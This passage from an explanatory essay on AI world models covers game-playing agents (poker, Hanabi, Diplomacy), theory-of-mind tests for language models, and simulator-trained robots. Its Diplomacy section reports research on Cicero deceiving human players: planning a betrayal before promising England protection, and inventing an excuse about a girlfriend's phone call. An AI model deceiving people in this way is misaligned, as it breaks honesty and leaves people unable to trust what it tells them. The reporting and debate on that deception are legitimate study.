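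Gains also appeared outside the seven domains. The team simulated 4,000 environments for OpenClaw, a general assistant that handles email, files and scheduling and was not part of the world model's training. Practice in these environments raised an agent's scores on two benchmarks of real tasks, from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. With an ordinary Qwen model as the simulator, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8, so the quality of the simulator mattered.

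In another experiment, one model served as both world model and agent. It was trained to predict single responses, with no practice in using tools, and then tested on real tasks. Its score rose on all seven benchmarks, including gains of 9 to 11 points on three outside its training domains. Better prediction may help explain the gains. Before acting, the model sometimes wrote down what it expected the software to do, and the share of these predictions that were correct rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

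In one task, the model had to set up a mailing list on a mail server that kept rejecting an address. Before the training, it expected the server to decide where to send a message before checking the address, so it kept changing the delivery settings until it ran out of time. After the training, it correctly predicted that the server would check the address first, and it fixed the list of valid addresses. The model was simulating the server internally as it decided what to do, although it had no separate module for simulation.

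However, the team compared the trained model only with the same model before this reinforcement learning. Some of the improvement might have come from reinforcement learning on any demanding reasoning task, and only a control group trained on something other than prediction could show how much. The three outside benchmarks also test software skills, such as calling functions and handling files, so they are evidence of transfer from one kind of software to another, where the environment responds in text and an agent can usually try again after a mistake.

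## Diplomacy, poker and Hanabi: predicting what others will do

A mail server follows the same rules whatever an agent wants. People are harder to deal with because they may change what they do based on what they expect the agent to do. The claim about world models covers people too, but whether a particular agent needs to predict other agents depends a great deal on the game.

### Playing without a model of the opponent

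Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and your opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If you always play paper, you win half the rounds and lose a quarter, so you gain 0.25 points per round on average. If you choose each move with equal probability, you average 0.

But no opponent can beat random play in the long run. A player who always chooses paper is relying on the opponent's habit. If the opponent notices and switches to scissors, the player loses a point every round, and each loss cancels the average winnings from four earlier rounds.

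Random play is the Nash equilibrium of this game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss and the rules favour neither side, an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. A system can therefore play safely without modelling its particular opponent. It only has to work out from the rules what a perfect opponent could do to it.

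In rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium strategy doesn't lose on average, but it doesn't win either. In a complicated game, real opponents make mistakes, and an equilibrium strategy wins without trying to exploit them.

### Poker: Libratus

Two-player poker is such a game. In January 2017, the program Libratus played 120,000 hands of no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading specialists and beat each of them. It won an average of 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands (the big blind is a fixed bet that one player must make at the start of each hand).

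Libratus prepared by playing against itself, using a method based on "regret". In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if the program plays rock and its copy plays paper, the program loses a point. Paper would have drawn and scissors would have won, so it adds 1 to its regret for paper and 2 to its regret for scissors. In later rounds, it chooses moves with more regret more often. It may favor one move at any given moment, but its average play over all the rounds approaches the equilibrium.

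This version of poker has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, too many to treat separately. Libratus (Brown and Sandholm, *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, 2018) first solved a simplified game that grouped similar bets and similar hands. During a real hand, it worked out a more detailed strategy for the current situation, while ensuring that the opponent was no better off than under the original one.

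A third part of the program used the professionals' bets only to fill gaps in its own strategy. Every night, Libratus picked out the bet sizes that they had used most and that its simplified game had left out, and computed replies to them. This differs from opponent modelling because the new replies would work against anybody. Brown and Sandholm write that "to a first approximation, Libratus did not perform opponent exploitation". Their reason is that, as in rock-paper-scissors, a program that changes its play to exploit an opponent's weakness becomes exploitable itself.

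Even bluffing does not require knowing anything about the particular opponent's psychology. If a player bets only with strong hands, her opponents can fold whenever she bets, so the equilibrium strategy includes some bets with weak hands. Calculating how many does require a kind of reasoning about minds, because the program has to consider what its bets would reveal to a perfectly rational observer.

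### Six players

The guarantee no longer holds when there are three players. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019). Each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far from the others as possible. With three players, any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many of these. If each player works out a different equilibrium and takes a position from it, two of them may end up side by side, in which case their combined positions are not an equilibrium.

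No one knows an efficient way to find equilibria in such games either, so Brown and Sandholm tried to beat people instead. Their program Pluribus learned six-player poker by self-play in eight days on a single server, at a cost they estimated at about $144. It then played 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker, and gained an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand (with a standard error of 25). Its strategy did not adapt to how its opponents played.

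Pluribus simulates how a hand might continue while it decides, although hidden cards make this difficult. A rock-paper-scissors program that looks one move ahead and assumes its opponent will keep playing at random would rate every move as equally good. It might then choose rock every time, and a real opponent would soon answer with paper. Pluribus avoids this problem by letting every player in its simulations, including itself, choose among four ways of continuing: its original strategy, or versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. An unbalanced plan then does badly in the simulation because opponents can switch to a strategy that exploits it.

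Both poker programs therefore have a world model, made up of the rules and a stock of possible opponents, but they make no predictions about any particular person. Brown and Sandholm offer a related explanation for why Dota 2 and StarCraft II programs lost once people had gained experience against them. The kind of self-play that trained OpenAI Five is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, so it may leave weaknesses for people to find.

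Pluribus had no theoretical guarantee of winning, and its success may be partly due to the nature of poker. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues suggest in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) that poker gives players few opportunities to cooperate.

### Hanabi: excellent with itself, hopeless with strangers

In Hanabi, the players are all on the same side. They hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees everyone's cards except her own. They try to lay down cards in five colours, each in order from one to five, for a maximum of 25 points. They have a limited supply of hints, and a player can use one to point out, say, all the blue cards in a partner's hand. The game ends if they play three wrong cards.

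Because hints are scarce, good players read more into them than they literally mean, and agents trained by self-play can learn to read them in ways that other agents don't. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with the best self-play method of the time. Each scored about 24 out of 25 when it played with a copy of itself. When agents from different training runs played together, the average fell to 2.52. In one pair, the agents had settled on different but equally good codes, so when the first hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", the second understood "play your second card".

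The paper explains the problem with a simpler game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents always settle on one of the nine, because it is worth more, and earn the full point with the partner they trained with. Two strangers who each pick one of the nine will match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. The sensible choice is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that a stranger can single out.

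Other-play trains agents to make that kind of choice:

1. The designers list the changes of label that leave the game the same. In Hanabi, these are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours.
2. At the start of each training game, each agent gets its own random relabelling, so what one sees as blue the other may see as red.
3. The agents then learn from reward as usual.

A code that gives blue a special meaning no longer works, because the relabelling may show the partner a different colour. In the lever game, the relabelling shuffles the nine equal levers, so the agents learn to pull the tenth.

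| Training method | Score with its own copy | Score with an agent from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, also learning to predict its own cards | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The agents in the third row had an extra training task, predicting whether each of their own hidden cards was ready to play, safe to discard or unknown. This task improved cooperation more than other-play did. Hu and colleagues suggest that it encouraged agents to act on solid information and confident predictions, which any sensible partner can follow, so they relied less on private codes.

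The researchers then recruited 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a published self-play agent, without being told anything about either. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random numbers that started their training, so scores with agents trained the same way are a poor guide to scores with people. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines this problem for other-play by pairing agents whose programs differ in implementation details.

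Other-play requires designers to supply the list of symmetries, and agents can still agree on codes that treat all colours alike, such as "any colour hint means play your fifth card". In three-player Hanabi, according to *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), other-play agents scored 23.98 with copies of themselves but 17.36 with agents from other training runs. Agents trained by that paper's method, which at its first level uses no conventions, scored lower with their copies (20.52) but almost the same with agents from other runs (20.41).

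None of these agents models its particular partner. They have learned a way of playing that makes sense to many partners, the cooperative counterpart of an equilibrium strategy. This has limited success with people, who use conventions that no list of symmetries captures. OpenAI Five cooperated tolerably with human teammates without such training, perhaps because Dota 2 players rarely need to interpret a partner's move as a coded message.

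### Diplomacy: how Cicero predicted people

Diplomacy mixes competition and cooperation. Seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War, compete for territories called supply centres. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at once. A unit can support another player's unit, so few players get far alone, but no promise is binding.

Self-play without human data did badly in Diplomacy. Bakhtin and colleagues, a team at Meta, report that an algorithm with superhuman results in two-player versions of the game performed poorly against several humans, even when nobody could talk, because its way of playing did not fit what human allies expect. To fix this, they used records of 125,261 online games between people. About 40,000 of these included the players' conversations, almost 13 million messages in all.

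Their program, Cicero, works through these steps each turn:

1. A model trained to imitate people takes in the board, the recent moves and Cicero's conversation with one other player. It gives a probability for each set of orders that this player might submit.
2. A planning algorithm called piKL adjusts the probabilities for self-interest, raising those of orders that would serve the player well.
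3. Cicero does this for each of its six rivals, using only the conversation that it has shared with that rival. If it has secretly agreed with Italy to attack Turkey, its prediction for Turkey leaves the agreement out.
4. The rivals also talk to one another where Cicero can't see. It therefore samples 1,000 combinations of their orders and gives more weight to combinations that coordinating players would be likely to choose.
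5. It picks the orders with the best expected result against these predictions, with a slight preference for orders that fit the conversation.
6. These orders, together with the orders it would like its partner to submit, form an "intent". A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes a message to match.
7. Filters throw out messages that are nonsense, that contradict the intent or that would harm Cicero's prospects.

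Cicero recalculates its intent whenever it sends or receives a message, and submits the latest version when time runs out.

The adjustment in the second step has a simple form. The probability of a set of orders *a* is proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ),

where τ(a) is the probability from the imitation model, Q(a) is how well *a* would turn out for that player, and λ sets how far to trust the imitation model. Suppose England has promised to withdraw, and the imitation model, having seen the promise, gives an 80% chance of withdrawing and 20% of attacking. Suppose also that an attack would be worth 0.1 more to England. With λ at 1, the chance of withdrawal stays at 78%. With λ at 0.1 it drops to 60%, and at 0.03 to about 12%. So Cicero has no separate lie detector. It doubts a promise to the extent that breaking it would pay. (The full algorithm repeats the calculation, with each side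 responding to the other's average play so far.)

In one of the team's examples, Cicero, playing France, offers England a truce. If England accepts, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will leave the Channel, and withdraws its own fleet. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack and attacks first. If England accepts on condition that France also abandons two territories, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies where they are, because moving them would leave it too vulnerable.

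This is an explicit model of other people, and its predictions depend on what Cicero does. Before sending a message, Cicero recalculates how all the players would act in response, and drops the message if the result is worse for itself. The model covers only orders for the current turn and ignores how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

### Forty games and an argument about honesty

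Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know that one of their opponents was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. No one's messages during the games suggested that they had noticed, though one player mentioned a suspicion afterwards.

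Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined the game records and disagreed. In one game, Cicero, again as France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany once England believed the promise. Park and colleagues argue that this can't have been a change of mind, because the plan came before the promise. In another game, Cicero explained a ten-minute breakdown by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. According to Inquirer's *AI is already deceiving us, experts warn*, Meta did not contest the findings when Agence France-Presse asked, and called Cicero purely a research project.

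Part of the disagreement is about what counts as honesty. Meta's team trained the intent model on games in which players seemed to be telling the truth, and conditioned each message on the orders Cicero planned to submit at that moment. This discourages false statements about its next move. But Cicero recalculates its plan after every message and doesn't have to tell anyone when the plan changes, and one of its filters is partly meant to keep it from revealing an attack. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classes Cicero as deceptive, even though its designers aimed at honesty, because the paper judges a system by what it leads others to accept.

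*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) examined how often Cicero deceived people. In 24 new games, 69 human players, who knew that bots were taking part, marked the messages they thought were lies. They suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages and 7.1% of one another's. But when the researchers compared promises with the orders that followed, they found that Cicero had broken a promise in 0.76% of its messages to people, while people had done so in 1.5% of their messages to each other. This method is rough, since only about half of the broken promises it flagged were real, and it missed betrayals that involved a general alliance rather than a specific move. Cicero certainly deceived people, but these figures give no reason to think it did so more than human players do.

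### How much the conversation mattered

Cicero won 20 of those 24 games. To test whether talking had helped, Wongkamjan and colleagues had Cicero play 180 games against copies of itself. In each game, three copies could send messages of some kind and four could not. The best kind of communication added 0.2 supply centres, which was too small to distinguish from zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. In the games with people, Cicero's suggestions changed a human player's plans 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for suggestions from other humans. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero is good because it has seen a great deal of Diplomacy and knows which moves to make.

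This weakens the picture of Cicero as a program that wins by understanding what people tell it, but it doesn't show that predicting people is useless in Diplomacy. All the players in the 180 games were Cicero, which could already predict its copies well from the board, so conversation had less to add. The researchers also removed only the messages, so every version still predicted the other players' moves. The earlier failure of pure self-play is better evidence that these predictions matter, though an agent might acquire the same knowledge as a habit, by imitating how people play, without making a prediction each turn.

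### Language models and false beliefs

Cicero needed a predictor built for one game, whereas a general language model is trained on text about people in many kinds of situations. Researchers have tested whether these models can infer what someone believes, mostly with the false-belief task, a story psychologists tell children about chocolate that is moved while its owner is away. Stories like this are common in the psychology literature, so a model may answer correctly because it has memorized them.

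*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes two ways researchers have dealt with this. Michal Kosinski had an assistant who did not know the purpose of the study write 40 new false-belief tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. New stories rule out memory of the exact words, but a model might still have learned how such stories usually end. Tomer Ullman tested for that by keeping the familiar story and changing one detail. In the original, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. In Ullman's version the bag is transparent, so the person can see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often still answered that the person believed the bag held chocolate.

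GPT-3.5 was an early model, and its failures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (January 2026) reports that reasoning makes models more robust on such tasks. Changing the wording is still the right kind of test because, like the detours in the Manhattan taxi study, it gives the model cases that its training data did not make familiar.

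Researchers have also looked inside the network. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied mainly Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model. They found a group of components in its middle layers that track whether a representation differs from the present state of the world. The same pattern appeared in stories about photographs. If someone photographs the chocolate in the first cupboard and then moves the chocolate, the photograph is out of date in the same way as the absent character's belief, but nobody's mind is involved. The pattern also appeared in tasks that did not use natural language.

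So the model seems to pass the test with a general skill that it applies to beliefs among other things, rather than through recall or a special faculty for understanding minds. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the network also does something specific to beliefs. The general skill is enough to predict where a person will look for his chocolate, but predicting whether he will keep a promise requires more, including some idea of what he wants.

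Answering questions about a story is also different from dealing with someone. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) tests models through their behaviour instead, and reports that they have particular trouble modelling their own mental states. Matthew Riemer and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken for language models, because they don't directly test how a model adapts to a new partner. A model might correctly say that its opponent plays rock half the time, yet not play paper more often. Cicero's designers built a planner to turn predictions into moves, but a language model that negotiates on someone's behalf has to do this itself.

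## Robots trained in simulators: the cube-solving hand and the racing drone

Agents that practised in simulated software carried much of their skill over to real software. This is harder for robots, because they practise in a simulator much like a game's physics engine and then have to deal with rubber, dust and wind that no program reproduces exactly.

A robot trained in a simulator can lose performance when it moves to the physical world, a loss called the simulation-to-reality gap. Engineers accept this loss because practice in the physical world is slow and expensive.

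### Where simulators go wrong

Most of the gap comes from small errors in four places.

- **Friction.** A simulator typically gives each pair of surfaces a fixed friction value. Real friction changes with dust, wear and moisture.
- **Contact.** Physics engines often let two objects overlap slightly and then push them apart. A tiny error in that push can decide whether a cube pivots on a fingertip or slides off it.
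- **Delay.** Sensors, computers and motors all take time. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 80 centimetres in 40 milliseconds, so a policy that never met a delay in training would steer from a place the drone has already left.
- **Sensor noise.** A simulator can supply exact positions, as Dota 2 did for OpenAI Five. A real camera gives a blurred image, from which the robot has to estimate where things are.

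In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind also describe practical problems with simulators. Somebody has to build a digital copy of every object, soft objects are very hard to simulate accurately, and making simulated images match a real camera's can take months.

Training can make these errors matter more, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward in the simulator, including moves that work only because the simulator is wrong. A policy trained entirely in a simulator never gets the correction from real play that Dreamer's policy gets.

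### Practising in many slightly different worlds

Domain randomisation is the usual remedy for mismatches between a simulator and the real world. Engineers vary the simulator's properties from one practice run to the next, so that the policy can't depend on any one setting.

Suppose two robot fingertips hold a 1-newton cube (about 100 grams) between them. Each fingertip presses with force *N*, and the friction coefficient is μ. The cube stays up if 2μ*N* is at least 1 newton, so a more slippery cube needs a firmer grip.

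| Friction coefficient μ | Least force per fingertip |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 newtons |
| 0.4 | 1.25 newtons |
| 0.5 | 1 newton |
| 1 | 0.5 newtons |

If the simulator always sets the friction coefficient μ to 0.5 and the reward discourages wasted effort, the policy will learn to press with slightly more than 1 newton. If the real value is 0.4, the cube falls. If the simulator instead draws μ at random between 0.25 and 1 for each run, a policy that can't tell the value must press with 2 newtons to be safe. It will then hold the real cube at any friction in that range, although nobody has measured the friction.

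More generally, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[R(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn at random from P,

where ξ is one complete list of simulator settings, P is the range of lists that the engineers allow, and R is the reward the policy earns with those settings.

With a friction coefficient of 1, the safe 2-newton grip is four times as firm as the cube requires, which makes the cube harder to turn. A policy with a memory can do better by starting at 2 newtons, easing off until the cube begins to slip, then tightening again and remembering how much force was enough. It then behaves differently in each world, although its parameters never change.

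### The hand

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI used only simulation to train the neural networks for a five-fingered robot hand. An existing algorithm worked out which faces to turn, and the networks learned to flip the cube over in the palm and turn the top face without dropping it.

The hand learned by PPO on the same training system as OpenAI Five, from about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The engineers did not choose the ranges of friction, cube size and other properties by hand. They used a procedure called automatic domain randomisation:

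1. Training starts in one simulated world. Each property has a lower and an upper limit, and at first the two are equal.
2. In some of the practice runs, the program sets one property exactly at one of its limits and records how well the policy does.
3. When the average result there is good enough, the program moves that limit outwards. If the result is poor, the program moves it back in.
4. The other runs draw every property at random from between its current limits.

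Friction might start at 0.5, then vary between 0.45 and 0.5, then between 0.45 and 0.55. The range widens only as the policy learns to handle it, so nobody has to guess the right width in advance.

On the real hand, a policy trained with randomisation ranges chosen by engineers averaged about two flips or turns before it dropped the cube or got stuck. The policy trained with the most automatic randomisation averaged about 27, but it had also trained for much longer, which may explain some of the difference.

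Akkaya and colleagues' best cube-solving policy solved six of ten scrambles that needed 15 face turns, and two of ten of the hardest scrambles, which need 26. Even a small chance of failure on each turn adds up over such a long task. A 60% success rate over 15 turns implies about 97% success per turn (including the flips between turns), and a 20% rate over 26 turns implies about 94%. Ten attempts are too few to estimate these rates precisely.

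These results also relied on sensors inside the cube that measured how far each face had turned. When the hand used cameras for this instead, it solved two of the ten easier scrambles and none of the hardest.

### A memory of the present world

The policy was an LSTM, like OpenAI Five's. Each practice run had its own physics, so a policy that inferred the physics of its current run could do better than one that behaved the same way in every run.

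Akkaya and colleagues looked for signs that the policy was adapting during a run. It took longer over its first few flips than over later ones. When they wiped its memory partway through a run, it slowed down and then recovered over the next few flips, and the same happened when they changed the simulated physics. They also trained probes to predict properties such as the cube's size from the network's hidden state. They call this emergent meta-learning, meaning that the network has learned how to learn.

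The wiping experiment is stronger evidence than the probes because it shows that the policy relied on something in its memory. It doesn't show exactly what the policy relied on, since wiping also erases the record of the cube's recent motion. But a policy that had lost only that record should have recovered almost at once.

The real hand also coped with some conditions that nobody had simulated. It kept flipping and turning the cube, though less well, when the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand, tied two of its fingers together or prodded the cube with a toy giraffe. Training in a wide enough range of simulated worlds had apparently prepared the policy for kinds of change that those worlds did not include.

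### The drone

In drone racing, pilots steer small aircraft through a course of gates using video from an onboard camera. *AlphaPilot* (2021), a paper on an entry in a million-dollar contest for autonomous racing drones, described such drones as still far from human performance in speed, versatility and robustness. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues presented Swift, an autonomous racing system, in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023).

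Swift flies with a camera, motion sensors and a computer on board. One part of the system estimates where the drone is, and a small neural network turns that estimate into thrust and turning commands. The network learned by PPO in a simulator, earning reward for progress towards the next gate and for keeping the gate in view. This took less than an hour on one desktop computer. The team then used real flights to correct the simulator:

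1. The drone flew the real course for about 50 seconds in total, while cameras around the hall recorded its true position.
2. The researchers compared the drone's estimates of its own position with the true ones, and the accelerations that the simulator predicted with the measured ones.
3. They fitted simple statistical models to these differences and added the models to the simulator.
4. The policy trained for a while longer in the corrected simulator.

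If the simulator predicts an acceleration of 30 metres per second squared in a tight turn but the real drone reaches only 27, the corrected simulator subtracts about 3 in similar turns. The policy then learns to start turning earlier.

OpenAI had trained its policy to tolerate many possible worlds, while the Swift team made its simulator match the real world more closely. The Swift team's approach suits a racing drone, because a drone that allowed for every plausible air resistance would have to leave a margin at each gate and would lose the race as a result.

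| Opponent | Races | Won by Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover, 2019 Drone Racing League champion | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta, 2019 MultiGP world cup champion | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper, three-time Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |

Swift also flew the fastest race, half a second ahead of the best time by the human pilots, who had practised on the course for a week. If Swift and the pilots had been equally good, Swift would still have had about a one in five chance of winning at least 15 of the 25 races, so the results put it among the champions but don't show that it was clearly better.

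Part of Swift's strength came from its fast reactions rather than from simulation. It took about 40 milliseconds to react, compared with about 220 for an expert pilot. At 20 metres per second, a drone travels more than four metres before the human pilot reacts.

### What Swift could not handle

Most of Swift's ten losses came from collisions with a gate or with the other drone. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that Swift was unaware of its opponent. It always aimed for the fastest expected time, so it could take too much risk when it was ahead and too little when it was behind. A human pilot with a clear lead slows down and flies safely.

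The pilots could also hit something at full speed and fly on if the drone still worked, but Swift had never been trained to recover from a crash. Its vision system depended on the course looking as it had during training, and a change in the lighting could make it fail. Kaufmann and colleagues expected that training in more varied conditions would help. This would be a form of domain randomisation for the vision system, which they had fitted to one place.

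Like Dreamer, Swift and the cube-solving hand used an explicit world model only in training. In their case the model was the simulator, and neither policy ran simulations to choose its next move.

### Balance from reinforcement learning, hands from demonstrations

Robots have improved a great deal since then, but simulation has helped with some skills more than others. Better reinforcement learning and low-level control now let humanoid robots perform highly dynamic movements, according to *HAF-VLA* (2026). Engineers usually train such controllers in simulators, because repeated falls while learning to balance would soon break a real robot.

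Robots that handle objects have relied more on real data. The leading approach is the vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *HuGe* (2026) credits such models, and related ones that predict video, with folding clothes, inserting connectors, setting tables and making coffee. They combine recordings of robots at work with what a network has already learned from text, images or video. The full title of *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) refers to more than 100,000 hours of real-world trajectories.

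In *CLIFT* (2026), Chen, Srikanth and colleagues combine the two sources. They adapted Gemini Robotics On-Device, a small Google DeepMind model, to the Unitree G1 humanoid robot. Human operators wearing virtual-reality headsets steered the robot for two hours per task, and the model learned to imitate them. A separate controller, trained by reinforcement learning, kept the robot balanced and carried out the model's commands.

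After imitation alone, the robot was still far from reliable. It had learned from situations that human operators got into, but its own mistakes led it into different ones. The same command could also have different results depending on delay, contact and how closely the controller followed it. These difficulties also separate simulators from reality. Chen and colleagues therefore had the robot practise on the real tasks. In each round it made 100 attempts per task, a reward model trained partly on human preferences scored them, and the robot's model trained again on the scored attempts. After two rounds it succeeded almost every time at packing a box, fitting a bottle into a cup carrier and passing a plate from hand to hand.

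Practice in the real world closed the gap between the simulator and reality here. The team could do this because dropping a plate does little harm. The robots that learned by Dreamer's method also relied on real practice.

### Video models as test tracks

Simulators can also test a robot that learned elsewhere. Choromanski and colleagues turned Veo 2, Google's video generator, into such a simulator by training it further on a large collection of robot recordings. It takes the current camera images and a planned series of robot poses and predicts the images that should follow. It is an explicit world model because its predictions depend on the robot's actions.

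In each test, the robot's policy receives an image and chooses a movement, and the video model generates the next images, which go back to the policy. This repeats for eight seconds, and then a person watches the video and judges whether the robot succeeded. Choromanski and colleagues compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot, using eight versions of a policy and five tasks, such as putting grapes in a box.

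In familiar scenes, the video model accurately ranked the eight versions by performance. The researchers then used an image editor to add new things to the scenes, and built the edited scenes in reality. The video model correctly predicted that the best policy's performance would fall only a little with soft toys lying around, more with a coloured cloth in the background, and most with an unfamiliar object to pick up.

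The predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.86 with the real ones. This figure comes from a handful of conditions, so it could easily have been noticeably higher or lower. A second measure is based on the real difference in success rate between conditions that the simulator ranks in the wrong order. If one condition really succeeds 80% of the time and another 60%, and the simulator reverses their order, the violation is 0.2. The worst violation for each condition averaged 0.06, so where the simulator got the order wrong, the real difference was small.

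The simulator's success rates were lower than the real ones throughout, so it is better for comparing policies than for predicting how often they will succeed. It also simulated contact poorly, especially with small objects, and in one video a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was holding another. Every policy did so badly with unfamiliar objects that there was little difference between them to rank.

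A simulated test can still reveal failures that would be risky to discover in reality. The policy reached for a banana, a more familiar object, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl. It touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to shut it. The researchers reproduced the two unsafe behaviours on a real robot with props.

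### The factory trial

Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, its most capable vision-language-action model, on 10 November 2026. The model packed car parts with a 96% success rate in a trial at Mercedes-Benz, according to Dotson's *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model* (2026). *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng, reports that a humanoid called Apollo 2 did the work at plants in Hungary and Germany. It picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the production line needed them and put them into the matching containers. A second model kept track of the work while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

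DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made or how long the trial lasted, and both matter. The true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 80% to 99% if the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, but only between about 95% and 97% if it succeeded in 960 of 1,000. If the rate is per bracket, a line that needs 1,000 brackets a day would have about 40 failures a day.

The model improved unevenly on other tasks. According to Zhidongxi's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！* (2026), the success rate rose from 0% with the earlier model to 93% for closing a toolbox lid and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

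The accounts of the factory trial don't mention any role for simulation, and DeepMind's statements about related models suggest training on real demonstrations. The policies in the Veo study came from Gemini Robotics On-Device, which learned from a year of recordings of people operating a fleet of two-armed robots. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026), Carolina Parada of Google DeepMind writes that the newer on-device model can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot from a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. Google DeepMind's model card for the on-device model (2026) lists test benchmarks run in simulation as well as on real robots.

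DeepMind may have used simulated practice for some of the robot's movements, such as keeping its balance. But the 96% is mainly evidence about learning from demonstrations, and it can't show that skills transfer from simulators.

### Does an accurate simulator need the data first?

The newsletter Understanding AI, in *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, doubts that simulation can replace experience. Chess programs became superhuman partly because a computer can reproduce chess perfectly. Nobody can write down the rules of the physical world in the same way, so, the newsletter argues, "gathering data is an essential precondition for creating a realistic simulation". If so, practice in simulation saves less work than it seems to, because somebody still has to do the hard part of gathering the data first.

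The hand is the harder case for this argument because its networks trained on no real data. OpenAI's engineers did know the hand's dimensions, and in an earlier project they had adjusted its simulated joints to match recordings of the real ones. Beyond that, they varied the simulator's physical properties instead of measuring them. They didn't need to know the friction of the real cube as long as the policy could handle any likely value. This took thousands of years of simulated practice, and the hand still failed on most of the hardest scrambles.

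Swift needed less than a minute of real flight data. The laws of motion and existing knowledge of propellers already accounted for most of how the drone flies, and the recordings supplied the rest. The resulting correction was for one drone on one course, and a different drone would need new recordings.

The amount of data needed depends on how much of the situation people can already describe with equations. They can describe most of it for a cube or a drone, but not for cloth, liquids or crowds, where the sceptics have a better case. Veo learned from an enormous collection of videos and then from a large set of robot recordings before it could predict eight seconds of table-top work. But most of that data was ordinary video, which is far easier to collect than robot recordings, and the trained model can show a robot near a person's hand without putting the hand at risk.

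The position paper *Scaling Simulation is Neither Necessary Nor Sufficient for In-the-Wild Robot Manipulation* (2024) goes further than Understanding AI, arguing that bigger simulators aren't necessary. The demonstration-trained robots of 2026 support that claim. But the paper is about robots that handle all sorts of objects in ordinary places, and simulators have a better record on narrower tasks.

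### Where transfer worked

| Robot | Practice in simulation | Real data used in training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hand | About 13,000 years | None for the networks | 2 of 10 hardest scrambles |
| Swift | Under an hour of computing, then a short second round | About 50 seconds of flight | 15 of 25 races |
| Unitree G1 humanoid | Probably the balance controller | 2 hours of demonstrations per task, then real practice | Near 100% on three tasks |
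| Apollo 2 with Gemini Robotics 2.5 | None reported | Probably large sets of demonstrations | 96% in a factory trial |

Both robots worked with solid objects that obey well-understood physics, and they observed the results of their actions many times a second. Each new observation replaced the prediction with what had happened, so errors had less chance to build up than they do over an imagined rollout. The simulators only had to be roughly right about the next moment, in situations close to those the robots would meet.

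Training also had to cover the conditions the robots would meet in the real world. The hand was trained on a very wide range of conditions, while for Swift engineers measured the particular place where it would fly. Swift's failures involved conditions missing from its simulator, which included no opponent, no recovery from crashes and no changes in lighting.

Engineers training a robot to cross a road could already simulate a van's brakes about as well as Swift's propellers, and they could randomise how wet the tarmac is and how worn the tyres are. Drivers are harder to simulate, because randomising their behaviour requires some idea of how they behave, including the few who don't look, and engineers have to get that from watching real drivers.

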